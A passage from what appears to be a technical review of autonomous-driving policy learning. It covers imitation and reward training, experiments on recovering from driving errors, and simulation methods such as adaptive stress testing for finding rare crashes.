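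Developers can also combine the two signals in the opposite order, by starting with self-play and using imitation to keep it human-like. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, first trained a large model to predict human driving. They then trained a small policy by self-play with the reward

r = r_task + α log π_ref(a|s)

where π_ref is the large model's probability for the chosen action. The policy earns more for actions that a human would be likely to take, and a further penalty keeps its whole range of actions close to the model's. Unlike a recording, the model can judge actions in positions that no human driver reached.

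On a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, plain self-play scored 0.710, the anchored version 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. In the closest of several simulated attempts, the average distance from the real drivers' paths was 12.7 metres with plain self-play and 4.1 metres with the anchor. Chang and colleagues also report that the anchored version had fewer collisions and departures from the road than the imitation models. The anchor may address the problem that Sisask and colleagues found, since human-like habits about who gives way are hard to write into a formula, but Chang and colleagues' test didn't measure right of way directly.

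### The strongest imitation planners

Imitation planners have improved too. *Sequence of Expert* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with Pluto, an existing imitation planner, and trained it four times with different random seeds. During a drive, two of the resulting networks take turns planning, switching at every step. This adds no computing time per decision, because only one network runs at each step.

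The method relies on the two networks having different weaknesses. In one example with another planner, the original network kept driving towards a parked vehicle until it crashed. When a second network alternated with it, the second network's plans to stop slowed the car enough that the original network began planning to stop too. Pairing networks from separate training runs improved the score by 0.85 points on average, compared with 0.20 for networks saved from the same run.

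| Planner | Val14, log replay | Val14, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pluto, without rules | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Alternating Pluto, without rules | 90.9 | 81.8 |
| Pluto, with rules | 92.8 | 89.8 |
| Alternating Pluto, with rules | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| DriveRL | 95.2 | 94.3 |

With hand-written rules to check its plans, the alternating planner scores within 1 point of DriveRL under log replay and about 3 points below it with reactive traffic. Without rules, it scores over 12 points below DriveRL with reactive traffic. Switching from log replay to reactive traffic lowers the score of the imitation planner without rules by 9 points and DriveRL's by only 1. DriveRL may have learned to handle interaction better, or it may just have adapted to IDM's behavior during training. A test with a different traffic model could help separate the two explanations.

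Li and colleagues chose the best pair on Val14 and reported its score on the same scenarios, a common practice that favours their method. When they chose the pair on separate scenarios, they got the same one under log replay but a different one with reactive traffic. Nearly all the pairs still did better than the networks they combined.

The four Pluto networks had almost the same error on recorded data, but their closed-loop scores ranged from 89.3 to 90.3, even after Li and colleagues picked the best version from each run. Scores also fluctuated during training, and the best score often came well before the end. A study that trains each method only once could therefore mistake a difference of up to about 1 point between random seeds for an effect of the training method.

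## Experiments on recovery after an early mistake

As in the Waymo comparison, an overall crash rate does not show whether a policy makes fewer mistakes or recovers from more of them. In an invented example, policy A drifts out of its lane in 200 of 10,000 drives and steers back in 190 of them, while policy B drifts out in 20 and steers back in 10. If every failed recovery ends in a crash, each policy crashes 10 times. But if crosswinds then push each car out of its lane in another 1,000 drives, A crashes about 50 more times and B about 500.

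To measure recovery, researchers have to move the car off its usual path and record what happens next. This tests how well the policy itself recovers, whereas the recovery cost u depends on how well an expert could recover after a mistake. Some experiments run this test. Others provide weaker evidence by comparing the overall scores of policies with different amounts of recovery training.

### Two early experiments

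Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a linear model set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. A person supplied the correct steering. Each round of training added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples.

Behaviour cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly alike and included few examples of correcting a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. SMILe, an earlier interactive method that switches at random among several learned policies, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

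Falls per lap is an overall failure rate, so it does not isolate recovery. The team's experiment with Super Mario Bros. shows recovery more clearly. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no example of getting free from one. It often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there. The policies trained interactively reached those positions during training and learned to get out.

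*ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes a Waymo planner that learned to recover from mistakes by training on altered recordings of human driving, without an expert correcting the planner's own drives. Its developers had about 60 days of human driving. To alter an example, they moved the midpoint of the car's path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the new point to the original end. The altered examples had a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the network would not learn to swerve. Some altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, which gave the network examples of events missing from the human recordings.

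The developers then tested five versions of the planner on 20 approaches to a bend, with different starting speeds, positions and headings. The version trained by plain behaviour cloning never recovered. The other four, which were trained on altered paths, all recovered from the ten slower starts, but only two recovered from all 20. Those two were trained with less weight on imitation relative to explicit penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

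All five versions handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following well, so an easy driving test would not have shown the difference between them. Displacement error on ordinary recordings was also misleading, because it was lower for plain behaviour cloning than for the final version.

### Recent tests from displaced starts

Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, ran a similar test in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*. They trained one steering policy by behaviour cloning and let two others drive in simulation during training. One of these drove in a simulator that shifts recorded images to match the car's new position. The other drove in a world model, a network that generates the next video frame from earlier frames and the car's motion.

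Neither used a reward. A separate planning network supplied the correct action. It was given the human driver's position a few seconds later in the recording, and it planned a path there from wherever the policy had taken the car. Without this information, the network did not steer back from bad positions.

The team then tested all three policies in another simulator, MetaDrive, starting each drive slightly off the normal position.

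| Training | Settled in its lane | Completed a lane change | Error on recorded driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Practice with shifted images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Practice in the world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy with the lowest error on recorded driving was by far the worst at recovering. The results are direct evidence that a policy can learn to correct small steering errors without rewards. But the tests covered only steering, and if the cases count as a random sample, 24 successes out of 24 are compatible with a true success rate of about 88 per cent. Training also differed in two ways at once, because the policies that practised recovering reached displaced positions and also had a planner that could find the way back.

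Some experiments start with a car that has already lost its grip, for example on ice. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) started controllers from 294 combinations of speed, spin, heading and sideways slide. They first trained their policy to race on a slippery track, where it learned to drift, and then trained it to recover. The policy received 100 points for regaining control and lost 50 for leaving the lane. It also lost 0.01 points at every step, which encouraged it to recover quickly.

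The policy recovered from 109 of the 294 starts. A controller that plans ahead with a simplified tyre model recovered from 43, and a classical path tracker that only steers recovered from 38. The policy also outperformed one trained only on recovery, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the difference to the racing practice. The policy's 37 per cent recovery rate partly reflects the difficulty of the test, because the team had widened the range of starts until no controller could recover from the most extreme combinations.

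The team repeated the test with a one-tenth-scale car, in 179 runs from three starting states. The policy did better than the path tracker from all three, and from one hard state it recovered half the time while the path tracker never did. A policy can therefore learn from rewards how to recover in conditions that ordinary human recordings hardly cover, though the experiment included no imitation-trained policy for comparison.

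Reward training does not guarantee recovery, however. In *CRRL* (2026), a reward-trained policy with no added recovery mechanism was stalled for 27 per cent of its time on a straight road, 36 per cent at a roundabout and 67 per cent at a T-junction. How training handles failures may matter, because the policy gets no experience of what to do next if a collision or a departure from the road ends the practice drive.

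In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) asked how the range of situations in the demonstrations affects driving. Kieto trained the final policy by behaviour cloning on 3.3 hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot. Each recording started up to 0.25 metres and 3 degrees off the normal position. In tests on empty roads, Kieto saw the policy leave the lane or the road, steer back and carry on, although the training data contained no recoveries from deviations that large.

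Kieto did not count these recoveries or train the same network both with and without the displaced starts. The policy may have learned to make larger corrections from the autopilot's small ones. It may also have relied on the lane positions the simulator supplied as input, which show the way back from anywhere near the road.

### Ways to learn recovery

The main training methods differ in how the policy comes to see displaced positions and in what corrects it there.

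| Method | Source of displaced positions | Source of the correction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise during demonstrations | Random disturbances while the expert drives | The expert's own response | The disturbances must be safe and may not resemble the policy's mistakes |
| Synthetic perturbations | Altered recordings | A computed path back | Images and traffic must fit the new position |
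| Expert correction | The policy's own drives | An expert or a planning program | Some positions have no good answer |
| Closed-loop imitation | The policy's own drives | Human recordings | The human was in a different place at a different time |
| Reward training | The policy's own drives | A formula | It needs many drives and misses whatever the formula omits |

*Lao Siji* combines several of these methods, and its developers removed them one at a time. They scored each version from 0 to 1 on 433 reconstructed scenes. A scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed 4 metres from its route. The complete policy scored 0.907.

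A program with access to a map drew paths that returned to the lane in 2 to 3 seconds from many of the positions that earlier versions of the policy had reached. Removing these examples lowered the score by 0.117. Removing the recorded frames with artificially shifted positions lowered it by 0.063, even though the examples from the policy's own drives remained. The shifted frames may have helped because they cover positions around every recorded frame, while the policy's own drives contain only the mistakes it happened to make. The developers did not test this explanation.

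Samples from displaced positions helped little unless something corrected the policy there. In earlier versions without the map program, samples from the policy's own drives raised the score by 0.111 when the developers penalised plans that came too close to road edges or other road users. Most of that gain disappeared without the penalties.

The training improved only the kind of driving it corrected. The version trained only on recordings ended 56 scenes off the road or off its route, while the final policy ended 16 that way. Both had at-fault front collisions in about 15 scenes. The map program's instructions never included slowing down, so practice gave the policy no examples of braking after a mistake.

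*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) compared expert correction with a form of closed-loop imitation. Both methods fine-tuned two camera-based policies, LTFv6 (a version of TransFuser) and VaVAM, for the same number of passes through the same scenes. Whenever the policy's plan strayed more than 3 metres from the human's recorded path, the closed-loop imitation guided the car back over 2 seconds and trained the policy on that return. In the expert correction, the policy drove freely, and a teacher that had learned from rewards showed how it would continue from each position.

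| Fine-tuning | LTFv6 score | VaVAM score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Return to the human's path | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| Teacher's correction | 41.8 | 37.1 |

Both forms of practice outperformed behaviour cloning, and the teacher's correction had the highest average score for each policy. With VaVAM, the standard deviation between training runs was 4.2 points for the return to the human's path and 2.1 for the teacher's correction, so the 6.4-point gap between them is uncertain. The overall scores can also hide changes in particular failures. LTFv6 caused a collision in 23 per cent of scenes after the teacher's correction, up from 10 per cent before any fine-tuning. Da Col and colleagues point out that it also drove further, so the distance between collisions stayed about the same.

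During the teacher's own training, colliding or leaving the road brought a penalty at every step but did not end the practice drive, so the teacher could learn to get back to normal driving.

An expert's correction helps only if the car can carry it out and the policy can perceive the reason for it. The map program in *Lao Siji* offers no path when the car is more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off its line, or when the return would need too sharp a turn. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) corrects a camera-based policy in CARLA. It estimates whether a situation is still solvable before using the expert's correction, and it matches the expert's field of view to the policy's. The estimate assumes that other road users won't react, so it can be wrong when they change their intentions.

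The strongest support for adding noise during demonstrations is still the theorem by Zhang and colleagues on spreading out the data. Displaced starts like Kieto's, which disturb the expert only once per recording, are a mild form of the same idea.

More correction may not help if the policy lacks information that the expert uses. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined this with robot arms in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. If executing actions in chunks helps mainly by limiting the build-up of errors, teaching the robot to correct its errors should remove most of that benefit.

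On a furniture assembly task, the team ran three rounds of expert correction, each adding 40 demonstrations that began shortly before a failure. They also varied the number of original demonstrations from 100 to 1,000. Both changes shifted the best number of actions only slightly, though accumulated errors mattered more with just 100 demonstrations.

Changing the expert had a much larger effect. When the expert's actions depended only on what the robot could see in its last two observations, looking again after every action worked best. When the expert also paused or repeated movements for reasons the robot could not see, carrying out several actions before looking again worked better. Expert correction fixed missed insertions, but the robot still sometimes lined up a table leg repeatedly without picking it up.

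Giving the robot a longer memory helped. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best long-memory policy succeeded in 93.2 per cent of trials, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best short-memory one. With 500 trials per policy, that gap could be due to chance, but the robot achieved the higher rate while looking again more often. Zeng and colleagues did not test driving, but a car that has stopped after a mistake could have a similar problem if it can't tell how long it has been waiting.

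### Whether practice matters more than the teaching signal

One hypothesis is that recovery depends more on practising on the policy's own mistakes than on whether demonstrations or rewards correct them. The closest test is a smaller experiment by Da Col and colleagues. They gave each policy the exact positions of roads and vehicles, which reduced computation enough for reward training to run to completion. All three versions below used the same network, and training for the last two started from the behaviour-cloned version.

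| Training | Situations in the training data | Teaching signal | Score | Kilometres per collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The human's | The human's actions | 68.2 | 0.25 |
| Expert correction | The policy's own | A reward-trained teacher's actions | 93.0 | 2.86 |
| Reward fine-tuning | The policy's own | The reward itself | 93.9 | 3.47 |

Moving from behaviour cloning to either form of practice raised the score by about 25 points, while the choice of signal changed it by only 0.9, which fits the hypothesis. The signal may matter more for the failure rates in the last column, where the reward-trained version had about 18 per cent fewer failures per kilometre than the corrected one.

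The experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of practice from that of the teaching signal. The teacher had learned from rewards, so its corrections passed on some of what it had learned. The corrected policy also switched from imitating a human to imitating the teacher when it began to practise. A cleaner design would add a policy that copies recordings of the teacher without driving, and another that practises with corrections from an expert that never used rewards. It would also measure recovery from displaced starts instead of an overall score.

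Expert correction reached 95 per cent of the teacher's score after 6,800 practice drives, compared with 6.2 million for reward fine-tuning. However, the teacher had already trained on 22 million drives, and expert correction needs fewer drives because it reuses that training. This is useful when the student needs camera images, which take a lot of computation to produce, and the teacher does not.

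Other experiments suggest that the policy's own mistakes matter less than the hypothesis implies. Two versions of *ChauffeurNet* recovered from all 20 displaced starts without driving during training, because their training data included recordings altered to show similar positions. In *Lao Siji*, artificial shifts still helped after the policy had practised on its own drives. For simple steering errors, the training data needs to include displaced positions with a usable correction, and a policy's own mistakes are only one source of them. Artificial shifts are probably a worse substitute for those mistakes in traffic, where a late decision also changes what other drivers do.

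None of these experiments settles whether policies learn to recover better from rewards than from demonstrations when both provide the same practice. Goff and colleagues found that policies can learn to correct small steering errors without rewards. The experiments offer much less evidence about recovery after braking late or pulling out too soon.

### A practical recovery test

Kieto proposes a test that any simulator with lane positions could run, but the study did not run it. The car starts 1, 2 or 3 metres to either side of the lane centre, pointing along the lane or turned 15 or 30 degrees away from it. It counts as recovered if, within 5 seconds and without a collision, it comes within half a metre of the centre and 5 degrees of the lane's direction, and stays there for 1 second. NAVSIM v2 also uses displaced starts, but it scores only one plan from each, so it can't show whether the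 car gets back to the lane centre.

The heading offsets should shrink as speed rises. A car at speed v that is turned by an angle θ, and can accelerate sideways at up to a, needs about

v²(1 − cos θ) / a

metres of sideways space before it is parallel to the lane again. With a = 4 metres per second squared and a 30-degree offset, the distance is about 2 metres at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) and 21 metres at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). No policy could keep the faster car on an ordinary road. Offsets of 10, 5 and 3 degrees at 8, 15 and 25 metres per second each need about 0.2 metres, which makes the speeds easier to compare.

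Even with sensible offsets, recovery from some starts may be impossible because of a barrier or another vehicle. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) distinguishes between the states from which a given policy can keep the car safe and the larger set from which some policy could. A tester can approximate the larger set by running a strong reference controller from the same starts. If the reference controller recovers and the policy does not, the policy is at fault, but if both fail, recovery may be impossible from that start.

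A policy that uses several past frames may react oddly if the simulator starts the car off-centre, because the frames won't show how it got there. The tester can instead override the policy's steering for a second to move the car off-centre, then hand control back.

An imposed error may still be easier to correct than one the policy makes itself. If a shadow made the policy steer left, the shadow may still be in view when the policy should steer back. The tester should therefore also save positions from just after each policy's mistakes, with the preceding frames, and start every policy from each saved position.

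The following example uses invented numbers. Policies A and B both match the expert on 99.9 per cent of recorded frames. At each speed, the tester combines five sideways positions (0, 0.5 and 1 metre to either side) with three headings and leaves out the one start with no offset in position or heading. This gives 14 starts, each run at 20 places, for a total of 280 runs per speed. The neighbouring lanes have traffic.

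| Speed | A back in lane within 5 s | B back in lane within 5 s | A collisions | B collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 275 of 280 (98%) | 269 of 280 (96%) | 1 | 4 |
| 15 m/s | 266 of 280 (95%) | 182 of 280 (65%) | 4 | 40 |
| 25 m/s | 224 of 280 (80%) | 56 of 280 (20%) | 20 | 150 |

The policies perform almost the same at low speed, but at 25 metres per second, policy A recovers four times as often. In the remaining runs without a collision, the car was still out of position after 5 seconds. A tester should report these runs separately, since a slow return is less serious than a crash.

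Average recovery times can mislead when two controllers fail on different starts. Suppose A takes 2.4 seconds on average and B takes 2.1, but B's average leaves out most of the hard starts because B failed them. On the 500 runs where both recovered, A might average 1.8 seconds and B 2.1. For this reason, Ilie and colleagues compare times only on starts that both controllers recover from.

The tester chose how often each start occurred, so the table does not give a failure probability. Suppose that in a million drives each policy goes off course 1,000 times, 900 times at 8 metres per second and 100 times at 25, with the same mix of offsets as in the test. A would then collide about 10 times (900 × 1/280 + 100 × 20/280) and B about 66 times. If B went off course only 100 times, in the same proportions, it would collide about 7 times and be the safer policy overall, even though it is much worse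 at recovering.

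## Searching simulation for rare failures

In a recovery test, the tester pushes the car off course and records what happens. But many crashes require an unlikely combination of events, such as a missed detection just before a pedestrian steps out. The tester may not know which combination to try, and random simulation is slow to produce such a combination.

Recorded driving has the same problem. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Waymo study of 6.4 million miles of driving. Eleven kinds of rare scene, including flocks of birds crossing the road and out-of-control motorcycles, made up only 0.03 per cent of the data. Testers therefore deliberately search for failures.

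### Scenario catalogues and recorded near misses

A scenario catalogue is a list of situations that engineers write by hand. Each entry fixes the road, the other road users and usually a trigger, such as a car that cuts in once the gap falls to 15 metres. Bench2Drive and InterPlan are examples. Engineers know what each entry tests and can run every new version of a policy through the same list. But a catalogue holds only the situations its writers thought of. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Learning from Risk* that hand-written traffic often fails to reproduce how several road users react to one another.

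Engineers can vary the settings of each entry, but the number of versions grows quickly. A cut-in with six settings, such as the gap and the two cars' speeds, has a million versions if each setting can take ten values.

Recordings contain situations that testers did not have to invent. To find near misses in them, testers often compute time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and 5 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 4 seconds. The measure is easy to compute but misses some dangers. If one car follows another 3 metres behind at the same speed, their time to collision is infinite, although the rear car could not avoid a crash if the front car braked hard. Xiong and colleagues point out that such measures also consider only two vehicles at a time, so they can miss danger that arises from several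 vehicles together.

Their alternative is a network that predicts a risk score for the next few seconds from the vehicles' past motion. It learns from scores computed with a detailed formula that is too slow to run on every recorded frame. On FLUID, a dataset of recorded traffic, the network reached an AUC of 0.792, meaning it ranked a hazardous segment above an ordinary one about 79 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't give the share of false alarms in ordinary driving, where hazardous segments are much rarer.

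A near miss in a recording also depends on how the human drove. The tested policy might have slowed down earlier and had no trouble, or it might crash in a segment that the human found easy. Lu and colleagues' classifier, which predicted whether a Waymo planner would crash, is closer to what a tester needs, but it too can select only from recorded situations.

### Optimising the settings of a scenario

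Instead of trying all million versions of a cut-in, a program can use the results of earlier simulations to choose later ones. It needs a score that measures how close each drive came to failing, such as the smallest distance between the car and any other road user. One common procedure, the cross-entropy method, works as follows:

1. Draw a few hundred combinations of settings at random and simulate each one.
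2. Keep the tenth of the drives with the smallest distances.
3. Fit a new distribution to the settings of those drives, draw from it and repeat.

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists other options, including genetic algorithms and surrogate models, which are approximations of the simulator that take less compute to run.

These methods work well when a few numbers fix the whole scenario in advance, but less well when something can change at every step. Smallest distance is also a poor guide to which failures matter. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a failure is almost always possible in simulation, because an oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, so they search for the most likely failure.

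### How adaptive stress testing works

In adaptive stress testing, a second program, the adversary, makes a decision at every step of the drive. It chooses a disturbance x, which may include another car's acceleration, a pedestrian's movement or an error in the sensor readings. The simulator applies the disturbance, the tested policy responds, and the adversary chooses again. The tester also supplies a probability model p(x) for the disturbances and a definition of failure. The objective is to

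maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T), subject to the drive ending in a failure

The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward at step t is

- 0 if the drive has reached a failure
- −α − βd if time has run out without a failure
- log p(xₜ) at any other step

Here d is the distance between the car and the pedestrian or other road user at the end of the drive. The constant α is so large that any failing drive, however unlikely, has a higher total reward than a drive without a failure. For a failing drive, the total reward is the sum of the logarithms, which equals the logarithm of the product in the objective, so the failing drive with the highest reward is the most probable one. The optional term βd gives the adversary some guidance early in training, before it has caused any failures.

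Lee and colleagues developed the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure. For cars, a failure can be a collision or a near miss, as in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021).

### A pedestrian crossing, with invented numbers

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 30 metres from a crosswalk. A pedestrian is walking towards the road and will be in the car's lane 3 seconds from now. The policy checks for pedestrians once a second, starting now. When it detects one heading for the road, it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 12.5 metres. At each check, the sensor has a 1 per cent chance of missing the pedestrian. This example sets α to 10,000 and omits the distance term.

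| Disturbances | Outcome | Adversary's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | The car stops well before the crosswalk | −10,000 |
| Sensor misses the pedestrian at the first check | The car stops 7.5 metres before the crosswalk | −10,005 |
| Sensor misses the pedestrian at the first two checks | The car hits the pedestrian at about 4.5 m/s | −9.2 |
| Pedestrian stops at once, then runs out when the car is 10 metres away (probability 0.000001) | The car hits the pedestrian | −13.8 |

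The third row is the most probable failure, at 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A program that tried one missed detection at a time would not find it. If the sensor misses only the first check, the car still has room to stop, and if it misses only the second, the car has already been slowing down for one second. The first miss lowers the adversary's reward and has no visible effect when it happens. It causes a failure only in combination with the second, so the adversary has to evaluate it over the whole drive.

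A test on single frames would also have trouble detecting this crash. At the first two checks, the policy drives on because its observation shows a clear road. At the third, it detects the pedestrian and brakes. Each action is reasonable given the observation at that moment, but by the third check the car can no longer stop in time.

Searching whole sequences takes a lot of computation, however. Even with two possible disturbances per step, a 100-step drive has about 10³⁰ sequences. Reinforcement learning avoids trying them all by running more simulations with openings that have led to good results for the search.

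### Results at a simulated crosswalk

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) ran the method on a car approaching a crosswalk at about 11 metres per second. The car used a modified version of the IDM car-following rules that treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead. At each step, the adversary chose six numbers per pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.

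The paper compared two kinds of adversary. One used tree search, which records the disturbances tried so far in a tree and extends the promising branches. The other was a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. Rewards closer to zero mean that the crashes found are more probable.

| Pedestrians at the start | Simulator steps, tree search | Reward, tree search | Simulator steps, network | Reward, network | Who was to blame |
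|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One, 4 m from the middle of the car's lane | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 | Car |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 | Pedestrian |

The second case exposed a real fault. The car ignored anyone who had not yet entered the road, so a pedestrian who kept walking could step out in front of it. The adversary hardly had to intervene, and the reward was close to zero. The suggested fix was to extend the car's sensing beyond the kerb.

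Koren and colleagues conclude that the network needs less than 1 per cent of the simulator steps that tree search needs. Their figures support this in the first and third cases, but in the second the network needed 43 per cent. The tree-search counts are also 100 times the average for a single run, to allow for unlucky runs. In the second case, a single tree search took about 18,500 steps on average to find a crash, far fewer than the network needed.

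Even a search that works perfectly may not find the most likely crash, because the reward uses −log(1 + M) instead of log p(x). Here M measures how far a disturbance is from its average, roughly in standard deviations. Ten disturbances with M = 1 lower the reward by 6.9 in total, while one with M = 9 lowers it by only 2.3, so the adversary gets a higher reward for the single extreme event. But under the normal distribution assumed for pedestrians and sensors, each disturbance lowers the log-probability by M²/2. This comes to 5 for the ten small disturbances and 40.5 for the extreme one, which is therefore vastly less probable.

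The original network needed access to the simulator's internal state and a separate training run for each starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) removed both requirements in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*.

Adaptive stress testing can also compare two policies. In the differential version by Lee and colleagues, the adversary acts on two simulators in parallel and searches for the most likely drive in which one system fails and the other does not. A developer could use this to find situations that a reward-trained policy handles worse than an imitation-trained one, even if the reward-trained policy scores higher on average. The developer would have to run the search twice, swapping the policies, because each run looks for failures of only one.

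### Crashes that no driver could have avoided

In two of the three crosswalk cases, the pedestrian caused the crash, so the result did not identify anything for engineers to fix. The adversary had worked as specified, because the definition of failure included every collision.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) narrowed the definition of failure. They counted a collision only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set share of the drive, as judged by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses. Most crashes in their crosswalk test were not the car's fault when the search used the ordinary reward. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point before every crash, and usually for more than a quarter of the drive. In one example,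 sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

Whether the car counts as blameless depends on the values used in the formulas. For a car at 11.1 metres per second and a stationary pedestrian, the settings used give a safe distance of about 9 metres, assuming no reaction time. Adding a reaction time of one second raises the distance to about 22 metres, so the car would have to respond much earlier to avoid blame.

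Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, assign blame by replaying the crash. Their system, CARS, picks the vehicle that poses the greatest threat at each moment and controls it with a network trained to cause collisions. After a collision, they keep that vehicle's path fixed and replace the tested policy with a reference driver. The reference driver follows the tested car's path but controls its own speed, braking as a careful and competent driver would under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute the original collision to the tested policy.

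They applied the same check to collisions from three other generators, using recorded city traffic from nuScenes. The last column gives the share of time steps in which the attacking vehicle accelerated, braked, turned or changed its acceleration more sharply than the limits allow.

| Generator | Collisions attributable to the tested policy | Infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
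| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

A count of collisions is weak evidence about a policy unless someone has checked how many were avoidable. The share judged avoidable depends on the reference driver. For CARS, it was 79.7 and 97.1 per cent with two other reference models. All three models avoided 73.8 per cent of the collisions, and 2.2 per cent were avoided by none of them.

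The attacking vehicle's training reward has terms only for approaching the car and hitting it quickly, not for blame. The high share therefore seems to come from how the attacker approaches, and it may not hold elsewhere. Without retraining, the share fell to 76.4 per cent on Chinese highways and 57.5 per cent on German roundabouts.

Part of that fall may come from the reference driver, which can brake but not steer around a threat. The test can therefore count a crash as unavoidable even when a small swerve would have prevented it. The replay also assumes that the other driver would have done exactly the same if the car had braked earlier. Xiao and colleagues tested only attacks by one vehicle at a time, with no pedestrians or cyclists.

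### Implausible disturbances

The probability model in adaptive stress testing helps exclude absurd scenarios, but its probabilities can be badly wrong. The crosswalk example treated two missed detections as independent. If low sun causes the first miss, the sun will probably still be low a second later. If the chance of a second miss after the first is 50 per cent, the probability of the crash is 0.005 instead of 0.0001, or 50 times higher. Koren and colleagues also simplified their pedestrians, who on average held their course whether or not a car was coming.

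Feasibility limits like those in the CARS comparison don't require probabilities. They exclude motion that no real vehicle could make, but they don't distinguish common manoeuvres from ones a driver might make once in a lifetime. For example, they allow a vehicle to brake at 6 metres per second squared on an empty road for no reason.

Traffic rules make a stricter filter, but they can exclude real dangers. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that requires other vehicles to keep to the correct direction of travel. This filter should remove wrong-way drivers, yet they are one of the paper's five test categories. Wrong-way drivers do exist, and a policy should at least brake for them. Even a plausible scenario can mislead if the simulated sensors or tyres behave unlike real ones, which a later section covers.

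### Many copies of one fault

A search that has found one way to cause a crash tends to keep using it. Corso and colleagues saw this in a second experiment from 2019, with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to the car.

They changed the adversary's reward to be larger for failures whose paths differed from those of earlier failures. To compare two paths, they divided each into the same number of segments and averaged the distance between matching segments. The search then found 15 failures of the original type, 4 in which the first car braked too little for a pedestrian, and 6 in which the second car followed the first too closely. The last two types pointed to faults in the driving rules.

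Crashes that follow different paths can have the same cause. If a policy fails to detect pedestrians in dark clothing, it might hit one coming from the left and another coming from the right. These crashes look different on a map, but one repair might prevent both. Nearly identical collisions can also have different causes, such as late detection in one and indecisive steering in the other.

### Using a policy's own failures to guide the search

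Do and colleagues designed SPHINX to search by cause. It works in a loop:

1. The policy drives in simulation. For each frame, SPHINX records which parts of the image influenced the policy, how uncertain its commands were and how abruptly they changed from the frame before.
2. A weighted sum of these measurements marks suspicious frames, and SPHINX groups neighbouring frames into short sequences.
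3. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, labels each sequence as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and writes a diagnosis.
4. A language model plans new scenarios that should provoke the same weakness, and a program turns the plans into simulator code.
5. SPHINX discards or repairs scenarios that don't run, break the filters or fail to reproduce the weakness. The developers then retrain the policy on the rest.

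In one example, a vehicle turned across the policy's path from the right. The original policy kept the throttle near its maximum and hardly braked, then steered sharply at the last moment. After retraining, it released the throttle early and was braking at 63 per cent of full force by the end of the same frames. The fault lay in the timing of a sequence of commands, which is why SPHINX diagnoses sequences rather than separate frames.

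Do and colleagues retrained four policies on scenarios from SPHINX and from two earlier generators that use language models, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker. They then tested the policies on cut-ins, sudden braking, parked vehicles pulling out, intersection conflicts and wrong-way drivers. Before retraining, the policies completed between 22 and 37 per cent of the scenarios without an infraction. Retraining raised this to 42 to 54 per cent with ChatScene, 58 to 70 per cent with LLM-Attacker and 86 to 93 per cent with SPHINX.

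These gains are large, but the test set pooled scenarios from all three generators, including SPHINX, so a policy trained on SPHINX's scenarios would have an advantage on part of the test. A fairer test would use scenarios from a source that none of the policies had trained on. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnosis, which would require running the same language models and filters without the information about the policy's weaknesses.

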